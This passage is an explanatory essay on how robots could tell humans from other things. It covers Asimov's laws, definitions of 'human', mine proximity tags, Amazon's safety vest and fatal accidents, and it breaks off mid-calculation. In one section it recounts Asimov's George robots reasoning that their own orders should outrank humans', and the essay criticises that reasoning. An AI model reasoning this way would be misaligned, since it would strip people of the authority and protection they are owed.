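# How a robot could tell humans from other agents: tags, reverse Turing tests and the people they miss

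## Why does a robot need to know that something is a human?

Human identification is the task of deciding whether something is a human being, regardless of who it is. A robot needs to do this whenever it has a rule that applies only to people, such as a rule to keep clear of them or to do what they ask. Engineers have proposed using radio tags, conversation, puzzles, cameras and heartbeat sensors, but each method misclassifies some people.

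The robot in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) patrols a warehouse where it may meet shelving, other vehicles and human workers. Suppose such a robot turns into an aisle and finds a worker, a coat stand with a jacket on it, and another robot. The coat stand will stay where it is, so the robot can pass within a few centimetres, and brushing a sleeve does no harm. The other robot moves, but its position can be known. In the fulfilment centres behind *CARVS* (2026), a method for routing fleets of delivery robots, every robot continuously transmits its location to a central planner. The worker transmits nothing, may step backwards without looking, and could break a bone if the robot hits her. The robot should also obey her if she tells it to take a tote to the packing station, but not if the same words come from a recording on a phone in the jacket pocket.

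### What Asimov's laws take for granted

The best-known rules of this sort come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and they first appeared in his story "Runaround" in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires a robot to obey orders from human beings unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

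Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in engineering. One of his first conclusions was that a robot under these laws must be able to tell humans from robots, and orders from casual requests. The First and Second Laws both depend on the term "human being", whose scope is disputed. A robot that can't tell which things around it are human can't tell when either law applies, even if it would obey both faithfully.

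The First Law arguably requires much less than this, because a robot that avoids running into anything also avoids running into humans, and it needs no notion of a human to do so. Much current practice works this way. According to *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026), recent work on industrial mobile robots treats people mainly as moving obstacles, which does prevent collisions. In *Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026), a memory system for fleets of warehouse robots, a language model must answer yes or no for each camera frame to whether any vehicle or agent is directly ahead, so a forklift and a person on foot get the same answer.

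A robot can prevent a surprising amount of harm by steering clear of everything, but this doesn't satisfy the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor, knocking the breath out of her. A robot that only steered clear of things would have left her there. A robot shouldn't go to such lengths to save an object, so it needs to be able to tell objects from people.

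Avoidance is also no use to a robot that has to touch things. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists power and force limiting among the modes of operation in current safety standards. The thresholds for this mode come from studies of what a human body can bear. A robot could keep to those limits with every object, but then it would handle a heavy crate as gently as it would a person. A person, unlike a crate, may also notice the robot coming. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation* describes an attempt to use this difference by estimating from the robot's camera whether a worker is aware of it, which only makes sense once the robot has identified the worker as a person.

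With the Second Law, avoidance doesn't help at all.

### Whom to protect and whom to obey

A robot therefore needs to identify humans for two reasons: to know whom it must not hurt and whose orders it must follow. A toddler who wanders into a warehouse, or a burglar who breaks in, is fully entitled to protection but should have no authority over the forklifts. One of the stories that Clarke quotes raises the question of whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who knows too little to foresee what the order will do. Asimov's Second Law, as he worded it, requires the robot to obey all of them.

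To protect people, a robot needs to know little more than that something is human. The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has one clause on detecting people in the truck's path and another on testing that detection, but the truck doesn't need to know who they are. Under speed and separation monitoring, another of the modes in the standards for collaborative robots, the robot adjusts its speed to how near a human is, and it doesn't need to know who that human is either.

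Before accepting someone's authority, a robot usually needs to know more than that they are human, and the further tasks have confusingly similar names. Human identification itself means determining only whether a human is there. *Review of methods and technologies to detect, count and identify people* (Comai, Stabile and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hou and colleagues mounted a cheap radar above the door of a meeting room. The radar could measure speed but not distance. They turned its echoes into spectrograms, which show how the speeds in an echo change over time, and trained a classifier to distinguish people coming in or going out from a moving curtain, a fan and an empty room. The classifier was right 97.5% of the time without identifying who had come in, which the task didn't require.

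Individual recognition means deciding which particular person someone is, as when a device in a home works out which member of the family is using it. Authentication means checking a claimed identity: someone presents herself as the owner, and the device must accept or reject the claim. A single piece of equipment can do both. In a system by Wei and colleagues that the same review covers, a loudspeaker gives out a continuous signal, a microphone beside it picks up the reflection from a person walking past, and the shifts in frequency reveal how that person walks. With one registered user, the system decides between owner and stranger. With several, it decides which of them is present, and in a group of 50 people it was right 96.6% of the time. (Readers who go to this literature should know that Comai and colleagues use "identification" for individual recognition, and "presence detection"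 for the question of whether anyone is there.)

A robot can pass one of these tests and still fail another. A correct password shows only that the sender has the password, and the sender may be software. Conversely, Clarke noticed that an attacker could disable a robotic security guard by ordering it to wait. The guard would correctly recognize that the attacker is human and that the order is a real order, and the Second Law gives it no further condition to check.

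### Misses, false alarms and proxies

A miss is treating a human as something else, and a false alarm is treating something else as a human. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between the two, which matters to anyone in the robot's path. Imagine 1,000 trials of a doorway radar that is right 97.5% of the time, half with a person in the doorway and half with only a curtain or a fan. It makes 25 errors. If they are all misses, the radar misses one person in twenty, but if they are all false alarms, it misses nobody.

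If the aim is to protect people, missing a human is a worse error than mistaking an object for one. A robot that takes a worker for a coat stand will pass within centimetres of somebody who may step back into it, whereas the opposite mistake only makes it slow down and lose a few seconds. But a robot that stops whenever it sees a jacket gets little done. False alarms can also be dangerous. In one of Asimov's novels, a robot that looks human confuses an ordinary robot and slows its reactions, which in an emergency could lead to serious harm to a real human.

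When a robot is deciding whose instructions to follow, mistaking a machine for a human can be worse than failing to recognize a human. If the robot fails to recognize a worker, it ignores her instruction, and she repeats it or fetches a colleague. If it mistakes a recording or a hijacked machine for a human, it follows the instruction, and the harm depends on what the instruction does. The order to stop is an exception, since ignoring a real one may hurt someone and obeying a fake one only wastes time. That is presumably one reason for the emergency stop button, which works for whoever or whatever presses it. The testers in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) all agreed to check that every robot had a working one.

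Both errors arise because sensors can measure only proxies for being human, which are signs that usually go along with it. For example, to avoid endangering anyone, the same testers replaced the people a robot might meet in a park with cloth-covered test pieces. A cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm across, covered in denim or in molleton, a less reflective cloth, represented a squatting five-year-old. The robot's laser scanner should detect both the cylinder and a thin chrome pipe that represents the leg of a charcoal grill. This is a sensible test of whether the robot detects objects, but a robot could pass it perfectly without being able to tell a child from a bollard.

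*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a more selective proxy, the alternating movement of legs. A laser scanner sweeps a flat circle around the robot at ankle height, and a pedestrian appears in it as two small clusters of points that take turns moving and pausing. The robot learns to navigate in a simulator that represents every pedestrian as two small discs moving this way. The pattern distinguishes people who are walking from table legs, but someone in a wheelchair doesn't produce it.

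### The case against relying on recognition

In 2009 two engineers, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University, argued that the First Law was moot because robots cannot infallibly recognise humans, perceive what they intend or reliably interpret a scene. They noted that commercial face-recognition packages still fell short of expectations when a person stood in a fixed position, and that many robots that supposedly recognised humans relied on indirect cues such as heat and motion, which worked only in constrained settings.

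That account of robot vision is now out of date. By 2026, *Industrial ReMEmbR* could instruct a general-purpose vision model to label whatever blocked a warehouse robot's path as a forklift, a vehicle or a person, and never just as an "obstacle". *CARVS* even claims that its robots "reliably detect and avoid nearby humans". But it makes this claim to justify leaving collisions between humans and robots out of a mathematical model, and it relies partly on the workers, who can easily step out of the way into the gap between a robot and the shelves.

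The evidence is now dated, and the argument always depended heavily on the word "infallibly". Humans don't recognise each other infallibly either. Clarke had already observed that Asimov's robots could do nothing useful unless they accepted some risk of breaking the laws, and if a law tolerates some risk, a robot can follow it using a recogniser that makes some mistakes. Murphy and Woods showed only that a robot can't keep the First Law as an absolute.

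Their other complaint, which they thought the bigger one, is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, and this would be a problem however good its cameras were. In law the robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up badly or failed to stop it. Woods more bluntly described our cultural view of robots as "anti-people, pro-robot" in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009). He and Murphy proposed replacing the First Law with one that puts the duty on people, under which nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole working system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

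European law has since moved in a similar direction. The Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) requires manufacturers of autonomous machines whose safety functions depend on sensor data to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how it was tested. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the Regulation applies to manufacturers and to other businesses such as importers. Murphy and Woods had placed responsibility on whoever puts the robot to work, which may be a different company, but in both cases people are responsible when the robot fails to recognise a human.

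This moves the responsibility but doesn't solve the technical problem. A deployer who must meet a high standard of safety will still want to know how often the robot mistakes a worker for an object. Murphy and Woods's substitute for the Second Law, that a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles, requires more recognition than Asimov's version, because the robot has to find the human and then work out what that person is entitled to. It might ignore a hacker completely, or politely ask for a superior's confirmation when an order exceeds the speaker's authority. Murphy and Woods conceded that this would take significant research.

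The evidence available to a robot for any of this comes in four kinds:

- something carried, such as a badge, a phone or an implant that announces its bearer;
- something said or solved, such as a reply in conversation or the answer to a puzzle;
- how a body looks, including its outline, its face and the way it walks;
- how a body works, including its warmth, its breathing and its heartbeat.

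## What should count as a human?

People recognise each other as human without needing a definition, but a robot's designers need one, if only to decide which of the robot's answers are mistakes. They could define a human by descent, as a member of the human species; by appearance, as anything with a human body plan; or by ability, as anything that can talk or reason. Each definition arguably excludes something that should count and includes something that shouldn't.

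### Descent, appearance and ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* distinguishes several senses of the word "human". In the biological sense, humans are the organisms of the lineage that split from the other hominins, the group made up of modern humans and their extinct relatives. On this definition, people are human because of their ancestry, whatever their current condition. A woman born without arms qualifies because her parents were human, and so does a child conceived in a laboratory dish, because the egg and sperm came from humans.

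The best candidate for a being that descent wrongly excludes is fictional. Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, reads Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments about beings whom people keep outside the category of humans. In "The Bicentennial Man", a robot called Andrew acquires an organic body over two centuries. Andrew argues that the important difference between a robot's brain and a human's is that human brain cells must die, not what the brains are made of, and then gives up immortality too. Mortality can't be the whole definition, since other animals are mortal, but by then Andrew has removed nearly every other difference. If the argument is right, descent excludes Andrew unfairly, because surgery can't give a robot human parents. No existing robot is comparable to Andrew, so this exclusion doesn't create a problem for engineers today.

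A definition based on descent also counts corpses as human, because death doesn't change a person's ancestry. A designer can exclude them by adding the word "living", but the robot then needs some way other than ancestry to tell who is alive.

A definition by appearance might require a head, a trunk, two arms and two legs in the usual arrangement. This would exclude an amputee and include a shop mannequin. A roboticist in one of the novels that Clarke quotes is happy with this sort of result, and argues that people would accept a robot that seemed human enough, without demanding proof. That may well be true of people, but a robot that used the same standard would apply the First Law to mannequins.

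Definitions by ability can be very short. Blum writes that what makes a human being human is to say "I". He means this as a claim about selfhood and freedom, not as a test for machines to apply. Used as a test, it would exclude every newborn baby and admit any program that can print the word. A stricter test, such as holding a conversation or reasoning through a problem, excludes more people and may not keep the machines out. Clarke was already asking in 1993 how a robot would interpret the First and Second Laws once machines could routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to work out through conversation whether the other party is a machine. (Asimov's story "Evidence" has a robot run for office while nobody can prove from its behaviour that it is one.)

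Appearance and ability fail as definitions of a human for the same reason. A defining feature must be one that all humans have and nothing else has. Otherwise the robot will miss the humans who lack it or mistake the non-humans that have it for humans. Philosophy Talk's *Nature vs. Nurture* mocks the habit of defining a species by ticking off features such as walking on two legs, reasoning and speaking. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called this "typological thinking" and held that Darwin had shown it to be wrong, because the members of any species vary. Defining humans by descent allows for this variation, since relatives can differ in almost any respect and still be relatives.

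### Three ways to lose the protection of the First Law

Asimov's stories are useful here because he kept the laws fixed and changed what "human" meant.

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the inhabitants of the planet Solaria seem to have left, but their robots remain. D.G. Baley, a ship's captain from one of the newer colonies, lands there with Gladia, who was born on Solaria, and Daneel, a robot built to look human. According to Fandom's fan-written guide to the plot, the robot in charge of an estate attacks D.G. and recognises Gladia as human, but not D.G. or Daneel. Daneel eventually works out that the Solarians had changed their robots' definition of a human to include only those with a Solarian accent.

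The estate robot doesn't violate the First Law by attacking D.G., since the law forbids it to injure humans and D.G. isn't one by the robot's definition. It classifies two of the three visitors correctly, though it is right about Daneel for a bad reason. D.G. realises that the rule must endanger the Solarians themselves, because a robot might attack one whose accent slipped for a moment. The rule would also exclude Solarian babies, who have no accent.

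Asimov returned to Solaria in *Foundation and Earth*, set thousands of years later. By then the Solarians have altered themselves into a separate species, and their robot police count only that species as human. This is also a problem for defining humans by descent. A robot that protected all members of *Homo sapiens* and no one else would have to protect every visitor to Solaria but none of its own masters. A definition that also covered the descendants of *Homo sapiens* would avoid this, but its author would have to think of including them in advance.

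*Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958) uses height instead of accent. The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall. Their commander, Devoure, wants a robot to kill a much shorter prisoner called Bigman. He can't order it to kill a human, because the First Law outranks the Second, so he tells it that Bigman isn't human. The robot comes from a society where everybody is tall, so it believes him, and Bigman only just survives.

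The robot's narrow experience is partly to blame, but its worse mistake is letting the person who gives the order also decide who counts as human. Devoure has authority under the Second Law, and he uses it to get around the First. A sensible precaution, at least where protection is concerned, would be to let an operator tell a robot that something is human but never that something isn't.

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) nobody gives the robots a bad definition. They reason their way to one. The manufacturer, U.S. Robots, wants to introduce robots on Earth, where they will meet plenty of irresponsible people whom the Second Law would oblige them to obey. It builds the George series to learn whose orders deserve obedience. George Nine and George Ten discuss the question and reason roughly as follows:

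1. A robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person in preference to an ignorant, immoral and irrational one.
2. Skin colour, sexuality and physical disability are irrelevant to this.
3. The Georges are among the most educated, principled and rational persons on the planet.
4. They differ from ordinary humans only physically.
5. So the Georges' own orders should take priority over an ordinary human's.

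Most of this sounds decent, and an amputee would want every robot to accept the second step. But the Georges misuse the first. They had to decide which humans to obey, and education and good character are reasonable grounds for that choice. They then use the same grounds to decide who counts as human. If they had to establish that someone was human before asking how wise that person was, the argument would never apply to the Georges themselves.

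They could reply that descent is as arbitrary as skin colour. This is a serious argument about which beings matter morally, and it is close to Andrew's. But a rule that protects humans doesn't imply that nothing else deserves protection, and people can write further rules for robots or animals if they think they should. The Georges instead make themselves the main beneficiaries of a rule that humans wrote for their own protection. Clarke traced this development through Asimov's fiction, where robots first count themselves as human alongside people and eventually count only themselves.

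### Who writes the definition

Clarke concluded that whoever supplies the definition of "human" can manipulate what the robot does. A designer could base the definition on skin colour, a range of heights or an accent without changing the wording of the First Law. Clarke quotes one of Asimov's robots, which worries that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". An inspector on Solaria who checked only that a robot had the First Law built in and always obeyed it would have found nothing wrong. She would also have had to check what the robot counted as human.

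The robots in that novel decide to count all members of *Homo sapiens* as human, because they expect "measureless destruction" if different robots work from different narrow definitions. That is a good practical argument for defining humans by descent. Such a definition gives every robot the same answer and leaves a designer no obvious place to add a condition about height or speech. But it can't stop people who want to exclude others from doing so. Blum begins his essay with slavery, which denied the humanity of people who were plainly members of the species.

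Engineers can also exclude people unintentionally. If they train a robot on labelled pictures of people, they may never write down a definition of a human, and the robot may then fail to recognise the kinds of people missing from the pictures.

Clarke also suspected that artificial devices were blurring the notion of a human. People already had artificial limbs, pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial lungs, and he asked whether this notion would gradually blur with that of a robot as they acquired more. He thought Asimov's most important robot novella showed that one could reasonably go further and argue that adding artificial parts to humans leads inevitably to the humanization of robots.

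An amputee is a good test of this. Suppose a robot has a checklist of ten parts: a head, a trunk, two arms, two hands, two legs and two feet. A man who has lost a hand scores nine. A woman who has lost both legs at the hip scores six. A shop mannequin scores ten. If the robot insists on all ten, it misses both people, and if it lowers the pass mark to six, it includes them but lets in the mannequin, along with most humanoid robots. No pass mark can admit the two people and keep the mannequin out, because the mannequin outscores them both. Nor does it help to give the woman credit for artificial legs, since the robot would then have to give a machine credit for its legs too. (Researchers have measured how real camera software copes with amputees, and it does make mistakes.)

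The operation does not change the woman's ancestry. She could also have her arms replaced and a pump fitted in place of her heart and still be just as much a member of her species, although each artificial part would blur the checklist further. Clarke's worry has more force if someone replaces everything, including the brain, because there may then be nothing left of the organism that their parents produced. Descent gives no clear answer in that case, but no patient is close to it. Replacing a woman's legs also does not give a robot human ancestors, so descent does not support the idea that prostheses must eventually make robots human.

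### Why the best definition doesn't tell a robot what to do

For protection, then, "living member of the human species" is the best of these definitions. It is nearly useless as an instruction to a robot, because ancestry isn't visible across a warehouse aisle. A laboratory could establish ancestry from a tissue sample, but a robot rolling towards somebody has a few seconds and no sample. Even a laboratory result would sometimes mislead the robot about what was in the aisle, because a hair from a jacket on a coat stand would test as human.

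Every working robot has to rely on a proxy for being human, and each proxy has exceptions. A robot that looks for an upright outline may overlook someone curled up on the floor. One that listens for speech overlooks people who can't speak, and one that looks for warmth may overlook someone in a well-insulated suit.

The definition is still worth having, because without it nobody could say which of these are errors. If the Solarians had treated an accent only as evidence that a speaker was human, the robot's failure to recognize D.G. as human would have been an error, and they could have dealt with it by adding another test. But they had made the accent part of the definition, so by the robot's own standard it had classified all three visitors correctly and they had nothing to fix.

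Real engineers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If they test a robot only on people who are standing up, it may score 100%, but they won't know whether it recognizes wheelchair users as human.

If a robot takes orders only from its registered owner, its designers don't have to define "human" to settle whom it should obey. They still need a definition to settle whom it should protect, because strangers are entitled to protection too.

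### Six hard cases

Here is how the definitions classify six things that a robot might plausibly come across.

| Case | By descent | By appearance | By ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | human | human | not human |
| Unconscious adult | human | human | not human |
| Corpse | human, unless the definition says "living" | human | not human |
| Mannequin | not human | human | not human |
| Person in a full costume or exoskeleton | human | doubtful | human |
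| Humanoid robot steered by a person elsewhere | not human | human | human, if the operator's abilities count |

An infant, like the toddler who wanders into the warehouse, needs protection but has no authority. If the infant cries, the robot may have a good reason to fetch a parent, but the infant hasn't given it an order. Ability is a poor guide to who needs protection, because the people who can do least for themselves often need it most.

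An unconscious adult also needs protection, and more than usual, since she can't step out of the way. She can't give new orders, but her earlier ones don't automatically lapse. If a supervisor tells a robot to keep the loading doors shut and then faints, the robot should keep them shut until someone else with the authority to change the instruction does so. But because her safety comes before her orders, the robot should open the doors at once if they are keeping the ambulance crew out.

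A corpse shouldn't count as human for either protection or authority. Nobody can injure a dead person in the sense the First Law intends, and a dead person can't give orders. People do expect a machine to treat a body with respect, but that needs a separate rule. A corpse and an unconscious person can look identical from across a room, so a robot that finds someone lying motionless should assume the person is alive until somebody competent has established otherwise. Calling for help unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than leaving a living person to die.

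A mannequin gets neither protection nor authority. A robot that mistakes one for a person loses a little time, as with the coat stand, though in a clothes shop the delays would add up.

A person in a full costume should get both protection and authority. So should someone in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a worker may wear to help with heavy lifting. The frame makes her outline look partly like a machine's, but a collision can still hurt her, and she is just as entitled to give orders as before. A costume makes authority harder to check than protection, because it may be obvious that someone is inside a mascot costume but not who it is.

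The steered robot reverses the infant's case. A technician at home might see through the cameras of a humanoid robot in the warehouse and speak through its loudspeaker. If a delivery robot knocks the humanoid over, it may do expensive damage, but it doesn't injure her. Her spoken instructions are still a human's, and could carry as much authority as if she were standing there. Protection depends on what kind of body is in front of the robot, while authority depends on who is responsible for the words. If her connection drops and software in the humanoid carries on talking in her voice, the words no longer have her authority, even though the machine may look and sound the same.

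## Can people carry tags that a robot recognises?

A robot can't check anyone's ancestry, but its owners can give people tags, which are devices on or in the body that signal the wearer's presence to machines by radio or magnetic field. Tags already stop machines from crushing coal miners and slow down the robots in Amazon's warehouses. Unlike cameras, they work the same way whatever the wearer looks like, so a miner who has lost an arm or is crouching in the dark is as easy to detect as any other. But the machine detects the tag, not the miner, and people have died when their tags were somewhere else.

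### How a miner's tag stops a cutting machine

A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum and carries it back along a conveyor, which ends in a boom that swings from side to side. Its operator often walks beside it with a remote control, in a tunnel that leaves little room to get out of the way. A person steers the machine, so it isn't a robot, but it stops by itself when a tag comes too close. Noll, Matetic and colleagues (2018), researchers at NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on safety at work, describe how this works in *Electromagnetic interference from personal dust monitors and other electronic devices*.

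1. Several generators on the machine surround it with a magnetic field that alternates between 10,000 and 120,000 times a second.
2. The tag on the miner's belt contains three small coils at right angles to one another, so that at least one picks up the field whichever way the miner turns. The changing field induces a voltage in the coils, and the voltage rises as the miner gets nearer.
3. The tag sends its readings by radio to a controller on the machine.
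4. The controller works out how far the tag is from the generators. If the tag is in an outer warning zone, the system sounds an alarm and may slow the machine. If the tag is in an inner zone, the machine stops.

A single reading shows only that the tag lies somewhere on a curved surface around one generator, where the field has the measured strength. NIOSH's experimental version of the system estimates the tag's position from where the surfaces around two or more generators cross. The readings vary even when the tag is still. Over thousands of laboratory measurements, the researchers saw variations of up to 30.5 cm, so whoever sets the zones has to leave a margin.

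### What the American rule demands

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American mines, made this equipment compulsory in 2015. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013. It found that such a system could have prevented 75 deaths from pinning, crushing or striking, 34 of them involving continuous mining machines, and about 238 injuries from those machines. Despite training, six miners died around these machines from 2010 to 2013, and another in February 2014. A summary from MSHA (2015) put the total for these machines since 1984 at 35 deaths, and projected that the rule would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over the next ten years.

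About half of the country's 863 continuous mining machines already had a system by January 2015, but most of those systems used a single tag, worn by the operator. The rule requires a tag for everyone on the working section, seven people on average. One commenter objected that the machines had killed only people who worked closely with them, so only those people needed tags. MSHA rejected this because none of the four systems then approved could detect a miner without a tag.

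When the machine moves from place to place or repositions itself, the system must give a warning and then stop the machine before it touches anyone. It doesn't have to do so while the machine is cutting. All 34 deaths happened when a machine was moving or repositioning, and an operator who had to keep well away during cutting might end up standing in the path of the vehicles that haul the coal. MSHA first proposed that the machine must always stop at least three feet away, but dropped this after critics said that magnetic sensing was too imprecise, and mines too varied, to guarantee any fixed distance.

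Under the rule, if a part of the system on the machine fails, the system must keep the machine from moving, except to get it out of a dangerous spot for repair. Somebody must check each miner's tag for damage and charge at the start of the shift, and the mine must correct any defect before anyone uses the tag. If a tag fails during the shift, the mine must give the miner another, but the rule doesn't require the machine to stop in the meantime.

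At least one manufacturer has partly closed this gap. Its system won't run the machine until one tag has registered as the operator's, and disables the machine if it loses contact with that tag. This protects only the operator, because when another miner's tag stops working, the controller receives no signal from it, just as it would if the tunnel were empty.

Official approval doesn't show how well a system detects people, either. MSHA approval for underground coal mines means that the system won't ignite gas in the mine. Officials evaluate its performance separately, as needed. The rule appears to be still in force, since eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, still listed it after an amendment to the mining title in June 2026.

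### Amazon's vest

Amazon's warehouses use tags to reroute robots as well as to stop them. Wheeled robots carry shelves of goods around a floor that people normally stay off, but when an item falls off a shelf, a technician has to go in and get it. In the past, technicians used the control system to mark the squares of floor where they planned to work, and the route-planning program sent the robots around those squares.

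The vest removes this step. A technician quoted by Amazon says he activates an "access path" on his vest before he walks onto the floor. Robots then slow down or change their routes to avoid him, and any that still get too close stop. Fortune (2019) describes a technician whose light-up belt halts the nearest robots while the others slow down or go another way. The planner can take the position of a worker wearing a vest into account in advance, as it does with the robots.

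Amazon had introduced the vest at more than 25 sites by October 2019, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *Amazon develops safety tech vest to prevent accidents with robots* (2019). A vice-president of its robotics division called the vest a huge success and cited more than a million activations. That figure comes from the company that designed the vest, and it measures use rather than how often the vest failed or how many collisions it prevented.

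The vest is one of several safeguards. Fortune mentions a chain-link fence around the robots, and Amazon says that 25 to 30 people on one technician's shift wear the vest, so the system doesn't depend on tagging everyone in the building. TechCrunch reported that the vest works together with the robots' own obstacle detection. That detection may still stop a robot if somebody climbs the fence without a vest.

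### No tag, a dead tag or a blocked signal

A tag can fail to protect someone in five ways: the person may never have had one, it may have stopped working, something may block its signal, it may be somewhere other than with the person, or somebody may have copied it. Copying matters more for authority than for protection.

The people without tags are mostly those whom nobody expected: a visitor who came in by the wrong door, a toddler, a burglar. A robot that treated everything without a tag as an object would endanger them all, and would be repeating the Solarians' mistake with accents. (Marking the machines instead would at least spare the toddler from having to carry anything.)

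Dead tags are easier to deal with because the employer knows they exist. If seven people have gone into an area and only six tags are responding, the system could stop the machines until somebody finds the seventh person. This would cause some needless stops, and it only works where someone counts people in and out.

A working tag can also fail because of interference from equipment close to it. In 2016 American coal mines had to start using personal dust monitors, which measure the dust in air drawn from near the miner's mouth. The miner therefore has to wear the monitor, and it sits on the same belt as the tag, which a separate safety rule requires. As the monitor's circuits convert the battery's direct current into alternating currents, they give off radio noise at some of the frequencies the tag receives. MSHA's *Notice to Underground Coal Mine Operators* warned that gas detectors, hand-held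 radios and the machine's own trailing cables could also interfere with the tag if they came within several inches of it.

Noll and colleagues tested how close other electronic devices could be to a tag before interfering with it. They put a tag at the outer edge of the warning zone, where the machine's field is weakest and noise can most easily drown it out. They then exposed the tag to increasing interference, at up to 37 frequencies, until the readings from two of the four generators froze. This produced a curve of how much noise the tag could tolerate. They then measured the noise from two dust monitors of the same model, two gas analysers, two laser distance finders and an air-sampling pump, and compared it with the curve.

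At 7 cm the dust monitor was noisy enough to interfere in three of the four positions tested, and it made this noise constantly. One of the laser finders also interfered at less than 15 cm (6 inches), but only while taking a measurement. The gas analysers did not interfere even at 5 cm, and none of the devices was noisy enough to interfere at 15 cm. To check the result, the researchers put a tag and a dust monitor on a mannequin's belt and varied the gap between them from 7.6 to 28 cm. When the gap was at least 15 cm, the system froze about as often as it did without the monitor.

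Noll, Matetic and colleagues (2017) explain the freezing in *Electromagnetic Interference with Proximity Detection Systems*. When a signal suddenly jumps, the controller rejects it and keeps using the last plausible reading. This is reasonable for a brief glitch, but if the controller rejects two generators' signals at once, it keeps the miner in the same place on its map while he walks up to the machine. NIOSH's modified system calculated positions this way but the commercial version did not, so a product on sale might go wrong differently. The 15 cm figure also comes from one type of system in one laboratory.

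A separation of 15 cm wasn't enough for a hand-held radio in the 2017 tests. The radio didn't disturb the magnetic readings, but whenever someone pressed the button to talk, it interfered from as far as 29 inches (74 cm) away with the radio link that carries those readings to the machine. A miner can hardly use a radio while holding it that far from his belt.

Apart from a few peaks, the dust monitor's emissions were within the US Navy's limits for equipment that has to work alongside other equipment. Two devices that are acceptable individually can still fail to work when worn on the same belt. In *Prioritizing Electromagnetic Interference Testing of Devices Used in Underground Coal Mines*, Homer, Damiano and colleagues (2021) had a panel of five researchers rate 69 ways in which interference could make mine equipment fail. The panel had to rely on judgement because too few failures were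 on record to calculate rates. The scale reserved its highest severity score for failures that endanger people and give no sign that anything is wrong, and a frozen position fits that description.

Miners have also blocked the signal on purpose. In January 2022 a continuous mining machine in Indiana pinned its operator against the tunnel wall and killed him. He was wearing his tag, but metal was shielding it, according to MSHA's *January 7, 2022 Fatality*. At another of the company's mines, an operator had covered the lower half of his tag with the bottom of an aluminium can. When the investigators shielded the dead man's tag in the same way and put it where he had been standing, the system placed it outside both the stop zone and the warning zone, as it had on the night. Without the metal, the machine stopped in every test at that spot. One of the machine's four generators had also failed,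 but the system hadn't detected this and let the machine move. The investigators concluded that this fault hadn't caused the death, though the rule requires the machine to stop when such a fault occurs.

### When the tag and its wearer part company

In January 2016 the conveyor boom of a machine in Kentucky crushed its operator against the wall just after he had bent down to move a cable. MSHA's *Final Report* concluded that he had been running the machine without wearing his tag for about half an hour before the accident. The tag was lying somewhere within contact range of the machine but too far away to make it stop. His foreman knew that the tag sometimes fell out of its pouch, and had joked about making him carry two.

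The investigators could tell this from the tag's motion sensor, which had recorded almost no movement. Evidently nothing in the system acted on that reading. An operator driving a machine through a tunnel on foot doesn't keep perfectly still for many minutes, so a tag that does is probably not on anybody, and the machine could have stopped until someone picked up the tag.

The most recent of these deaths happened on 5 March 2026 at Deer Run Mine in Illinois. MSHA's *Machinery Accident Fatality Report* describes how a 32-year-old operator was driving his machine by remote control when its tail swung and pinned him. His tag was inside the tail, surrounded by metal, so the system placed it outside the stop zone and let the machine run wherever he stood. The manual warned against putting the tag on the machine. Another operator, whose own tag was in the same spot on a second machine at the time,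 said that this was common practice. A foreman had caught the victim doing it a week earlier and told him not to, but took no further action.

These deaths show that good electronics aren't enough if workers find the tag a nuisance and the system can't detect whether anyone is wearing it. They don't show that the tags are useless. Accident reports like these leave out the lives that tags have saved, and in the Illinois tests the machine stopped every time it approached the dead man's tag in the position where he should have been wearing it.

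### Would an implant be better?

A person can't drop an implant or leave it behind. The best-known implanted tag for people was VeriChip, a glass capsule about the size of a grain of rice that went under the skin of the upper arm. It held a 16-digit number, which a hospital could look up in a database to find the patient's records.

A chip like this is passive, meaning it has no battery. A coil in the reader produces an alternating magnetic field. When the reader is close enough, the field induces a current in a smaller coil inside the capsule, and this current powers the chip. The chip sends its number by varying how much energy it draws, which the reader detects as small changes in its own coil.

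An implanted chip works much like the miner's tag, at similar frequencies, but over a far shorter distance. The miner's tag has a battery and only has to measure the machine's field, whereas the implant has to draw its power from the reader's field. Beyond a short distance, the field from a coil falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance about a thousandth of it is left. A hand-held reader can typically read such a chip from about 10 cm away.

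For a robot that is about to run into somebody, 10 cm is no use. Suppose it is moving at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, takes 0.5 s to react, and then brakes at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.6² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.8 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 m

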